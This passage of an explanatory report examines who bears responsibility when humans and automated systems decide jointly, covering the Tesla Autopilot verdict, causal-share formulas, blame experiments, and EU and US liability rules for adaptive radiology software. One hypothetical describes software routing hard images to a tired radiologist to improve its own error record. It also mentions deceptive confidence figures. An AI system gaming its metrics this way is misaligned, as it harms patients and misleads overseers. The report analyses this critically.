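In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a bystander's death in a Model S crash. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), the award against Tesla was about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of the total, so Tesla's share of the fault is a poor guide to what the verdict would cost it.

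Tesla appealed, and the case was still before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in November 2026. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Benavides's estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot's defects contributed to the crash and that the driver had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

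Much of the dispute is about whether a carmaker should be held responsible for drivers' recklessness that it could have prevented. A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to stop reckless drivers (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that such damages encourage companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. On the figures above, that limit would be about $129 million.

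The jury divided the fault between the driver and the carmaker. Blaming only the driver could make him a moral crumple zone, Elish's term for an operator who takes the blame for a failure over which he had little control. McGee had more control than the Volvo participants, because he chose to reach for his phone.

### What carries over to other work

People in other jobs would probably learn to satisfy a sensor as drivers do, because the habit depends on how the alarm works, not on driving. A hospital might require radiologists to keep each image open for 30 seconds, or use an eye tracker to check that they have looked at all of it. Some would learn to meet the requirement while thinking about something else, and the hospital's records would still show them as attentive. The Volvo experiment also suggests that a class on the software's weaknesses may not outweigh months of watching it work.

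The size of these effects in drivers doesn't predict their size in other settings, such as radiology. A driver may have three seconds to act, but a garbage bag in the road is easy to recognise. A radiologist can look again or ask a colleague, but a tumour may be hard to find even for someone who suspects the software is wrong. The driver also usually learns of a failure at once and may be hurt by it, whereas the radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for years.

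Driver monitoring also provides little evidence about systems that respond to inattention by taking work away. A lockout gives the driver practice because it makes her drive. Learning to defer can reduce a radiologist's practice by sending her fewer images when her predicted accuracy falls.

Researchers have tested a system in a driving simulator in which the person drives and the automation takes over only when an eye tracker detects distraction. This keeps the driver in practice, but she may look away more if she knows the car will take over. One proposed remedy is not to announce when the backup is active. However, drivers using Autopilot learned the timing of its warnings within a month, so drivers might also learn to recognise when an unannounced backup is active.

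## Who is responsible for a joint decision: causal share and blame

The jury in the Florida crash case put Tesla's share of the fault at 33%. Juries reach such figures by judgement, with no formula to check them against. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposed a formula for one part of the problem, causal responsibility, which is how much a person's own contribution determines the outcome. A person with very little causal responsibility can still take most of the blame.

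### Measuring the human share

The formula starts from how uncertain the outcome is. Its unit of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when an outcome is certain and grows as the outcome becomes harder to predict. If an outcome Z can take several values z, each with probability p(z), its entropy in bits is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47. The conditional entropy H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for someone who already knows the machine's output Y. The human share of the outcome is

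share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

The human share is 0 if the machine's output fully determines the final decision, leaving no uncertainty, and 1 if the output gives no information about the decision.

Suppose a radiologist sees the software's answer on each image and then makes the final decision. She and the software each answer "fracture" on half the images and "no fracture" on the other half, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If she agrees with a fraction a of the software's "fracture" answers and the same fraction of its "no fracture" answers, her share is −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

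| She agrees with the software on | Human share |
|---:|---:|
| 50% of images | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |

Her share is still 0.72 when she accepts 80% of the software's answers, because someone who knows only those answers can't tell which ones she will reject. When she accepts 99%, her share is almost zero, although she still makes the final decision on every image.

The causal share is an average over many decisions, so it can't show how much the radiologist contributed to one missed fracture. Douer and Meyer intended it for designing systems and contrast it with a formula for single events. That formula sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change for that person's decision to make a difference. If three radiologists vote unanimously to clear an image and the majority decides, one colleague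 would have had to vote the other way for any one radiologist's vote to settle the result, so N is 1 and each radiologist's responsibility is one half.

When a person makes the best possible use of a machine set to the same priorities as hers, her causal share falls as the machine improves relative to her. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, it drops below 20% once the machine's d′, a measure of how well it tells the two kinds of case apart, is more than double hers. They applied the model to autonomous weapons and concluded that governments' promise to keep a human in the loop can be misleading, since a person with a major formal role may contribute very little to the outcome.

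### Why a larger share can mean worse work

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students who played quality inspectors. The students had to decide whether each rectangle they saw came from a group of mostly short ones (good items) or mostly long ones (defects). A red or green light showed a machine's classification. The researchers set each student's ability to tell the groups apart by changing how much the groups overlapped. Every student judged 100 rectangles with a weaker machine and 100 with a better one.

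| Student's d′ | Machine's d′ | Best possible use: human share | Measured human share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The model came close in most conditions, but students with low ability and a good machine had almost four times the share they should have had. Their extra influence made the results worse, because they reached a d′ of 2.0 with the machine and would have reached 2.3 by copying the light. In a second experiment with 30 students, the same combination produced a share of 43%, so the first result was probably not a fluke.

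The second experiment also included a machine that was just as good at telling good items from defective ones but had a much lower threshold for calling an item defective, so it wrongly flagged 65% of good items. With this machine the students' share rose to 85%, above the predicted 73%. People therefore take back influence from a capable machine if it is set up for priorities that differ from theirs. This could happen in a hospital if a vendor tuned its software for a goal that the radiologists don't share.

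The formula counts every departure from the machine's output as a human contribution, whether or not it improves the decision. Suppose a radiologist agrees with the software on 95% of images when she is fresh, which gives her a share of 0.29. Late in the day she loses concentration on one image in five and answers those at random. Her agreement falls to 86% and her share doubles to 0.58, although the increase comes entirely from her random answers.

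Two radiologists can also have the same causal share for opposite reasons. If the software is right on 99% of images, a radiologist who checks every image and corrects every error agrees with it 99% of the time. A colleague who checks nothing but clicks the wrong button on one image in a hundred agrees with it equally often, so both have a share of 0.08. A third who always chose the opposite of the software's answer would have a share of zero, because anyone who knew the software's answer could predict hers.

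The formula can still be a valid measure of influence, but a hospital that set a minimum human share as proof of good oversight could meet the target by tiring its staff.

### Shares in a system that adapts

Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model ignores time and assumes stable behaviour. That assumption fails for an adaptive system, which is designed to change its behaviour. They also acknowledge that their worked application leaves out mental load and stress, and they kept the sessions in the student experiments short enough to avoid fatigue.

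Suppose a radiologist agrees with the software on 80% of images in the morning. In the afternoon the software shows her only its most certain answers, and she agrees with 99%. If she reads equal numbers of images in each half of the day, her pooled agreement is 89.5% and her pooled share is 0.48. Her actual shares were 0.72 in the morning and 0.08 in the afternoon. An inquiry into a fracture missed in the afternoon would greatly overstate her usual influence at that time if it used the figure for the whole day. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at different times to see whether it settles, but it may never settle in a system that keeps adapting.

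A performance model causes a further difficulty because the full formula measures how much uncertainty remains for someone who knows everything inside the machine, including its analysis and final answer. In an adaptive system, this would naturally include the predictions about the person. Suppose the radiologist agrees with 80% of the software's answers overall, but the performance model can divide the images into two halves, one on which she will agree 98% of the time and one on which she will agree 62% of the time. For someone who knows these predictions, the remaining uncertainty is 0.55 bits. Her share falls from 0.72 to 0.55, although she has made the same decisions and the predictions have not influenced her.

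Predicting a decision is different from causing it. A friend who always knows what a radiologist will order in a restaurant is not responsible for her choice. But on this version of the measure, the radiologist's share in a decision would be zero if the software predicted it perfectly. She would have almost no share in any error that the software could predict, even one she made freely.

Measuring how much one party limits another's options would avoid the confusion. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) develops such a measure for people and machines that move through the same space. The measure bases responsibility on how far one party's action reduces what the others can feasibly do. The same idea might suit software that hides cases or disables buttons, though someone would have to adapt the mathematics from movement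 to decisions.

### The responsibility gap

Blame for a joint decision depends on what each person knew and could have done, as well as on their causal share. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap. If neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do, neither has the control that blame requires. The machine can't deserve blame either, so there may be harm for which nobody is responsible.

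The main reply is that people can be held responsible for earlier choices. A hospital that can't predict what its software will do with a particular image still chose to buy it, and decided how to test it and which images the software may keep. If the software is too unpredictable to trust with a task, the mistake was giving it the task. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) also mentions Kiener's idea of "responsibility abundance", in which so many people could be responsible that it becomes hard to say who is.

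In most hospital cases, several parties seem to share responsibility. When an adaptive system misses a fracture, the radiologist, her head of department, whoever set the handover rule and the vendor have all contributed. Adaptation makes the outcome harder to predict because it now depends on a model of the radiologist as well as a model of the image, but all of these parties still contribute to it. The practical danger is that each can blame the others.

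### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Douer and Meyer describe one way this can happen, a "double bind" in which an organisation gives an operator a duty without the authority to carry it out.

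In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) looked for such a mismatch in an Israeli cheese factory. Sensors show the control-room operator when a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and shows a tank as empty when it still contains milk. If the operator then starts the cleaning, detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Walking over to check a tank that turns out to be empty costs 750 shekels in lost production.

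Since 99.975% of the alerts are correct, checking is rarely worth the cost. The operators estimated that they could correctly remember the state of a tank nine times in ten. Even when an operator remembers that a tank still has milk in it, the alert is right 99.8% of the time. In that case, checking has an expected cost of about 748 shekels, and obeying the alert about 11. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, and an operator who does so has a causal share of zero.

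The researchers then asked five people at the factory about an operator who had obeyed a false alert and lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. A control-room operator thought the man bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker all held him fully responsible or close to it. Douer and colleagues rightly call these five answers anecdotal, but the gap between zero and nearly full responsibility is what one would expect from Elish's idea.

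The four critics had a better case than the zero suggests. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours. A call to the supervisor would probably have exposed the false alert. The calculation averages over all alerts, so it doesn't reflect how suspicious this one was to anyone who knew when the tank was last filled. Whether the operator deserved blame depends on whether he had any reason to ask the supervisor.

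The main reply to Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone" is that operators with little control often still have some, so people can use the label to excuse carelessness as easily as to expose injustice. Making one person answerable may also give that person a reason to check, but this works only if checking can change the result. A radiologist can't check images that the software never shows her, even if she is answerable for them.

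### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful human control over autonomous systems*, a 2018 article by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for the kind of control that would keep people responsible. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the facts and human reasons that matter in the situation. The second, tracing, requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person who designed or used the system, understands what it can do, and recognises their own responsibility for its effects.

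Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Handover software would fail the tracking condition if it assigned images to meet a vendor's sales target rather than to the reader who would serve the patient best. It would fail the tracing condition if the engineers who understood the performance model knew nothing about the department, and the hospital managers who knew the department had never heard of the model.

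Douer and Meyer object that demands for meaningful control give designers nothing to measure, and that an organisation can meet these demands by adding a person who has no effect on the outcome. They propose that control is meaningful only if the person has some causal share in the outcome.

Their test would catch the most blatant cases, but it measures only the operator's control. The formula counts everything the software does as the machine's contribution, even when the software is following a handover rule that a committee of radiologists wrote and tested. The committee may have more control over what happens to patients than the colleague who reads the images, but the human share would not include its influence. A low share shows that the operator has little control, but someone else may have enough.

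### Two experiments on blame

Nyilasy and colleagues studied how working with an AI changes the way people assign responsibility. In four online experiments with 1,801 participants in total, people read about a two-member team at a bank that had processed loan applications badly, for example by discriminating against some applicants. The team consisted of an employee and either a human colleague or an AI system, and the story gave no hint about which of them had caused the problem. In some versions participants imagined themselves as the employee, and in others they judged someone else in that role. They divided responsibility between the two team members on a slider from 0 to 100. The table gives the average share assigned to the employee. Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations.

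| Experiment | Person judged | Teamed with a colleague | Teamed with an AI | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Self | 41 | 48 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | Another employee | 51 | 65 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | Another employee | 54 | 65 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Self | 48 | 59 | 0.52 |
| 4 | Self | 45 | 56 | 0.46 |
| 4 | Another employee | 55 | 64 | 0.40 |

People consistently gave the human more responsibility when the other member was an AI, even when they were that human. In the second experiment, participants also rated how freely each member could act, and rated the AI as less free. These ratings statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect. But participants gave them after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already chosen.

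The slider may explain part of the result. It let participants divide responsibility only between the human and the software, so those who thought that software can't be responsible for anything had to assign responsibility to the human and could not assign any to the bank or the developer. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, which all used imagined cases from one industry. People who face real consequences may accept less responsibility.

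In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered experiment, 274 participants oversaw an autonomous delivery drone. They watched ten videos of the drone getting into trouble, and for each one had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. The screen showed six actions, of which an AI had disabled none, two, four or five as unsafe, depending on the group. The correct action was always available in the first nine videos, but in the last one every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they were for the crash on a seven-point scale.

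Participants with only one available action felt much less responsible than the others. The paper gives a test statistic (H = 98.87) but no effect size. A standard conversion gives an effect of about 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another. In the first nine videos, the support improved decisions only when it left participants a single action.

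Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But in the last video nobody had a meaningful choice, because every action led to a crash. People with two buttons felt responsible for the crash, although they were no more able to prevent it than people with one. This feeling seems to have depended on the appearance of choice, possibly because they had made real choices in the earlier videos. A company that wanted its operators to accept blame would only need to leave a second button on the screen. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices, a danger that Sterz and colleagues had already raised.

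AI increased people's sense of responsibility in one paper and reduced it in the other, but the two papers make different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human partner with an AI, while Faas and colleagues kept the AI and changed how much freedom it left the person. Both results fit the idea that people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to choose. If that idea is right, a bank employee who could only click "approve" might not receive the extra responsibility that participants gave to human members of AI teams.

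The drone and loan findings are harder to reconcile on how people see the AI. Participants in the drone experiment could rate themselves, the AI and its developer separately, and they held the AI and the developer about equally responsible. Faas and colleagues worry that people treated the software as a moral agent. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people shifted responsibility away from the AI. Repeating the loan experiments with separate ratings for the employee, the AI, the developer and the bank would show how much of this difference comes from the slider.

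### When the system expected the error

Neither experiment tested how people assign blame when an adaptive system predicts that a person may make an error but does not warn her. Suppose that at four in the afternoon, the software estimates that a radiologist has a 40% chance of misreading the next image. It sends her the image without showing her the estimate, and she misses a fracture.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) offers rules for assigning responsibility when an AI can hand cases to a human. If the AI keeps a case and gets it wrong, the AI and whoever designed the handover mechanism are responsible. If it hands over the case and the human gets it wrong, the human is responsible. These rules make sense if asking a human is always the cautious choice, but much less sense if the AI predicts that the human will fail.

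The same paper has a more useful formula, which compares an action a with an alternative a′:

blameworthiness = max{0, P(harm | a) − P(harm | a′)}.

If the software had a 45% chance of misreading the image, handing it to the radiologist reduced the risk, so the blameworthiness of the handover is zero. If a rested colleague with a 15% chance of error was free in the next room, the blameworthiness is 0.25. An inquiry therefore can't conclude from the prediction alone that the handover was wrong, and must also establish what else the hospital could have done with the image. Qi and colleagues also reduce the blame when an arrangement saves costs, which hospital managers may find more reasonable than patients do.

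The argument for moving responsibility to designers and deployers starts from the radiologist's ignorance. Blame normally requires that a person could have understood what was going wrong, and she didn't know the software had marked her as a poor choice for this image. The designers knew the system would produce such estimates because they built it to do so. They and the hospital decided what should happen when an estimate was bad, and could have arranged for a second reader, a break or a warning.

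*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that many accidents that look like freak events involved hazards that people in the organisation already knew about and failed to act on. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some people among the many teams at NASA and its contractors knew that a seal could fail. An adaptive system can scatter knowledge in a similar way. The software holds an estimate of the radiologist's performance, her manager knows which colleagues are free, and she knows how tired she feels. Only the people who design the whole arrangement can bring this information together.

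The reply is that someone can predict how often errors will occur without knowing that a particular reading will be wrong. If the estimate was accurate, the radiologist would read 60 of 100 such images correctly, and nobody could have said in advance that this one would be among the other 40. Similarly, someone who holds one ticket in a lottery of a million can be almost certain that it will lose without knowing that it will. The estimate may also come from averages that don't fit the radiologist, and when impairment is rare, most alarms from even a good detector are false. If vendors could be blamed for every prediction they recorded, they would also have a reason to stop recording predictions, which wouldn't make patients safer.

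This reply rebuts the claim that the designers knew she would miss this fracture, but it doesn't excuse the rule that sent her the image. People blame a driver who overtakes on a blind bend for taking the risk, even if he doesn't know that a car is coming. The hospital also takes its risk repeatedly. If it makes 1,000 such handovers while a colleague with a 15% error rate is free, it can expect about 250 more errors than if the colleague had read the images. Nobody can name those patients in advance, but the hospital can be practically certain that there will be some. If the estimates are too high and her real error rate is 20%, the expected excess is 50, so the strength of the charge depends on how well the performance model has been tested.

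Even if the designers and the hospital are responsible for the rule, the radiologist may still be at fault. If she was answering messages while she read the image, she deserves some blame whatever the software predicted.

The reason for the handover also matters. Suppose a vendor's contract measures its performance by the errors its software makes on the images it reads itself. On 100 difficult images, the software would get 55 right and the tired radiologist 50. Handing them to her removes 45 errors from the software's record and adds 50 to hers, so the vendor looks better while five more patients get a wrong reading. This exploits her variability in the second sense, since she would be unlikely to agree to take the images if she knew the reason, and it would also deliberately make her a moral crumple zone.

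Showing her the estimate would give her the missing knowledge, and therefore some responsibility for what she does next. That is fair if she can take a break or pass the image to a colleague. If she has to read the image anyway, the warning doesn't help her prevent the error, and it leaves a record that she knew the risk. The drone experiment suggests that she might still accept the blame if the screen had offered her more than one button.

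## Legal duties and liability

Several overlapping sets of European rules can apply when a tired radiologist misses a fracture that the software predicted she would miss. The EU's AI Act regulates systems before harm occurs. Data protection law limits automated decisions about people. Product liability law compensates people injured by defective products, and national negligence law covers careless professionals and hospitals. Legislators did not write these rules with models of human performance in mind, so applying them to an adaptive system often means guessing what a court would do.

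### What the AI Act requires of vendors and hospitals

Most of the duties in the 2024 AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In the radiology example, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Article 14 covers human oversight. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

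- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect unexpected performance
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (the Act uses the term "automation bias")
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output, in any particular situation
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

A radiologist can't override a reading that the software never shows her. The vendor could reply that someone else is the overseer, such as a senior colleague who reviews a sample of the images she doesn't see. Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to be the person who reads the images, so this arrangement may satisfy it if the colleague can act before a wrong reading harms the patient.

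The AI Act's duty on automation bias is weak, because providers have to enable overseers to be aware of the bias but don't have to show that they resist it. In the Volvo experiment, more than a quarter of the drivers who had taken a class on the car's limits still hit the object. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does too little about how design and context cause the bias, and that authorities will find the awareness duty hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are also no clear standards for when oversight is "effective". EU vehicle rules, by comparison, specify how many seconds a driver can be distracted before the car must warn them.

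Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties as a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and notify the authorities. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The hospital would therefore have to tell the radiologist that she will be subject to the system, but not necessarily show her each estimate of her accuracy.

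As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as managing workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The EU postponed them mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

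Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the new duties as long as their design stays the same. It is unclear how this applies to software that keeps learning. A vendor would probably argue that the learning procedure is the design and hasn't changed. A regulator could answer that what matters is the system's behavior, which has changed if it sent a radiologist sixty images a day in 2027 and twenty in 2029.

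The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product law, including medical device law, already gives equivalent protection. The Commission may then limit some of the AI Act's requirements, including vendors' duty to make oversight possible (Article 14), but not hospitals' duty to appoint competent overseers (Article 26). Hospitals could therefore keep their full duty under the AI Act while vendors' duty comes partly from product law.

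### When adapting to a worker is itself regulated

Diagnostic software is usually a medical device, and it is high-risk if it needs an outside body to assess it before sale. An adaptive system can also be high-risk because of how it treats the radiologist. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers systems intended to allocate tasks on the basis of "individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", and systems intended to monitor or evaluate workers' performance. Such systems are included because they can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights, according to *Recital 57* (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

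The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this broadly. Personal traits may include "inferred productivity traits" and performance ratings, and performance includes both the quality and speed of work. The Commission reasons that complex or visible assignments can lead to promotion, while repetitive ones can prevent it. In the closest example on the Commission's *Employment* page, which the Commission considers high-risk, a law firm scores its associates on billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness, then uses the score to allocate client work.

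Software that routes images by a radiologist's predicted accuracy would probably be high-risk too, even though it chooses between a person and a machine, while the law firm's system chooses among people. Point 4(b) is not limited to choices among people, and the radiologist loses work whether the images go to a colleague or a machine.

Adding a manager who can change the assignments wouldn't help much, because under the draft guidelines human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. Under EU data protection law, profiling includes predicting someone's performance at work.

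The vendor's best argument is safety, because the draft guidelines exclude systems that employers use "purely and exclusively for medical and safety reasons". It is unclear whether this exclusion also covers allocating tasks, because it appears in the discussion of monitoring but the passage ends by placing such systems outside the whole of point 4(b). The guidelines also don't settle whether "safety" includes patient safety. A hospital that used the same estimates to save radiologists' hours or to appraise staff would probably lose the exclusion in any case.

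Small differences in design could therefore change the answer:

| What the system does | Under point 4(b)? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over images when its own confidence is low | Probably not | Little, as it uses no data about the worker |
| Counts the images she has read and stops at a limit | Unclear | Whether a count is individual behaviour or a neutral fact about the shift |
| Estimates her accuracy from past readings and routes images accordingly | Probably | Whether a pure patient-safety purpose excludes it |
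| Warns only her that her accuracy may be falling | Probably not | Whether this changes if her employer can read the warnings |
| Sends her manager a daily accuracy score | Yes | Little |

The fourth answer comes from the Commission's view that a tool to support workers is not high-risk if it flags problems only to those workers and doesn't press them to produce more.

These guidelines are still a draft. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not bind courts, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

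A hospital can also take on the vendor's much heavier duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that an organisation becomes a provider if it uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. For example, if a department head gave a chatbot the department's reading records and asked it to score each radiologist for next month's rota, the hospital might become the provider of a high-risk system even though it wrote no software.

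### Emotion, fatigue and manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 18 treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, and mentions systems that detect fatigue in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. Software that estimates a radiologist's fatigue from her eye movements is therefore outside the ban. It may still be high-risk, because the draft guidelines classify systems that measure fatigue, brain waves or heart rate that way if employers use them to monitor performance.

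A system that bases its estimate only on her past readings doesn't infer an emotion. Stress and boredom are harder cases. A heart sensor intended to measure mental effort also responds to anxiety, so a system could infer an emotion its designers weren't looking for. In separate guidelines from 2025 on prohibited practices, the Commission allowed software that tracks where students look during an online exam, but not emotion recognition that infers their interest and attention. By analogy, a hospital could probably record which parts of an image the radiologist looked at, but not use her face to infer that she was bored.

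The same guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and heartbeats. A system that inferred trust from how often someone accepted its advice, as Srinivasan and Thomason tried to do, would be outside the ban even if trust counts as an emotion. The Commission also reads the safety exception narrowly and excludes general monitoring of stress at work from it. It is unsettled whether the exception would cover a system used to reduce errors that harm patients.

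Another ban in Article 5 comes close to the second sense of exploiting variability, which is obtaining a response that the person would not give on reflection. It covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else. A vendor that held back weak suggestions until the radiologist stopped checking could meet these conditions, since patients would suffer from the errors. Inflated confidence figures are also deceptive, but if they made diagnoses more accurate overall, the vendor would dispute that they were likely to cause harm. It is therefore unclear whether the ban covers deception that improves the average result, which is also the hardest case to judge ethically.

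### Decisions that draw strongly on a score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data.

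Companies used to argue that Article 22 didn't apply if a person formally made the final decision. The Court of Justice narrowed that argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would owe her full protection, because the bank could say its employee made the decision and SCHUFA could say the bank did.

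In radiology, the judgment could protect both the radiologist and the patient. Sending the radiologist one fewer image would hardly have a significant effect on her. But if her manager relies strongly on the software's lower rating of her accuracy to cut her hours, the rating may itself be an automated decision, and she could ask for a person to review it. In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice also ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data. A radiologist could use this right to find out whether her rating came from her own readings or from the average for her age and experience.

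If software decides that no human needs to look at a patient's image, that might count as an automated decision with a significant effect on her, although it is unsettled whether a diagnosis is legally a "decision". If a radiologist signs every report but accepts 99% of the software's answers, the patient could argue that the radiologist draws strongly on them. The court did not set a percentage, and a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether the radiologist checked. Records of whether the radiologist opened the images, and for how long, would be more useful.

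### Claims against the manufacturer

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets an injured patient claim against a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. She has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. The directive covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

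The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from something within its control, such as software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. Suppose the software infers that a radiologist performs badly after four o'clock, when in fact her hospital schedules its hardest cases then. It starts reading her afternoon images itself instead of passing them to her, and misses several fractures. The vendor could be liable even though the software was sound when sold.

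An old product may also come under the new rules because its AI system keeps learning. The directive's recitals treat a substantially modified product as new from the date of the modification, including when the change results from an AI system's continuous learning. Courts will have to decide when a system's ordinary adjustment to a radiologist becomes a substantial modification.

Courts also have to decide what counts as a defect in a system that reduces errors overall. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A vendor could show that its routing prevents fifty errors for every ten it causes. A patient who suffered one of the ten could answer that a simple check, such as a second reader for confident negative results, would have prevented hers. The overall reduction in errors supports the vendor's case, but it doesn't show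 that this risk was acceptable.

A patient usually has no access to the vendor's records. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that her claim is likely to be true. The vendor can rebut either presumption with evidence.

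The vendor can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that the radiologist also made a mistake, though it may be able to recover part of the payment from her or the hospital under national law. This gives her some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone. The directive does not compensate a radiologist who loses income or a promotion because of a wrong performance estimate, since it covers only injury and some damage to property and data. She would have to rely on employment or data protection law.

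The hospital is normally liable under the directive only if it has substantially modified the product. A claim that it should have arranged a rest break or a second reader falls under national negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Negligence and juries in the United States

In the United States, a patient who sues a radiologist for negligence generally has to show that the radiologist failed to meet the standard of care of a reasonable specialist and that this failure caused an injury. Expert witnesses tell the jury what that standard is. As AI becomes common, the standard could include using it, or checking its output in a particular way. A hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, for example if it ignores evidence that staff are overworked.

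A claim against the vendor usually alleges a defective design or an inadequate warning. In many states the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. For an adaptive system, the alternative could be the same software with a warning to the radiologist or a minimum number of images sent to a second reader. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, a question the new EU directive settles. Medical device manufacturers can often meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor, who is then responsible for telling the patient. This rule makes less sense if the software handles the image without a doctor.

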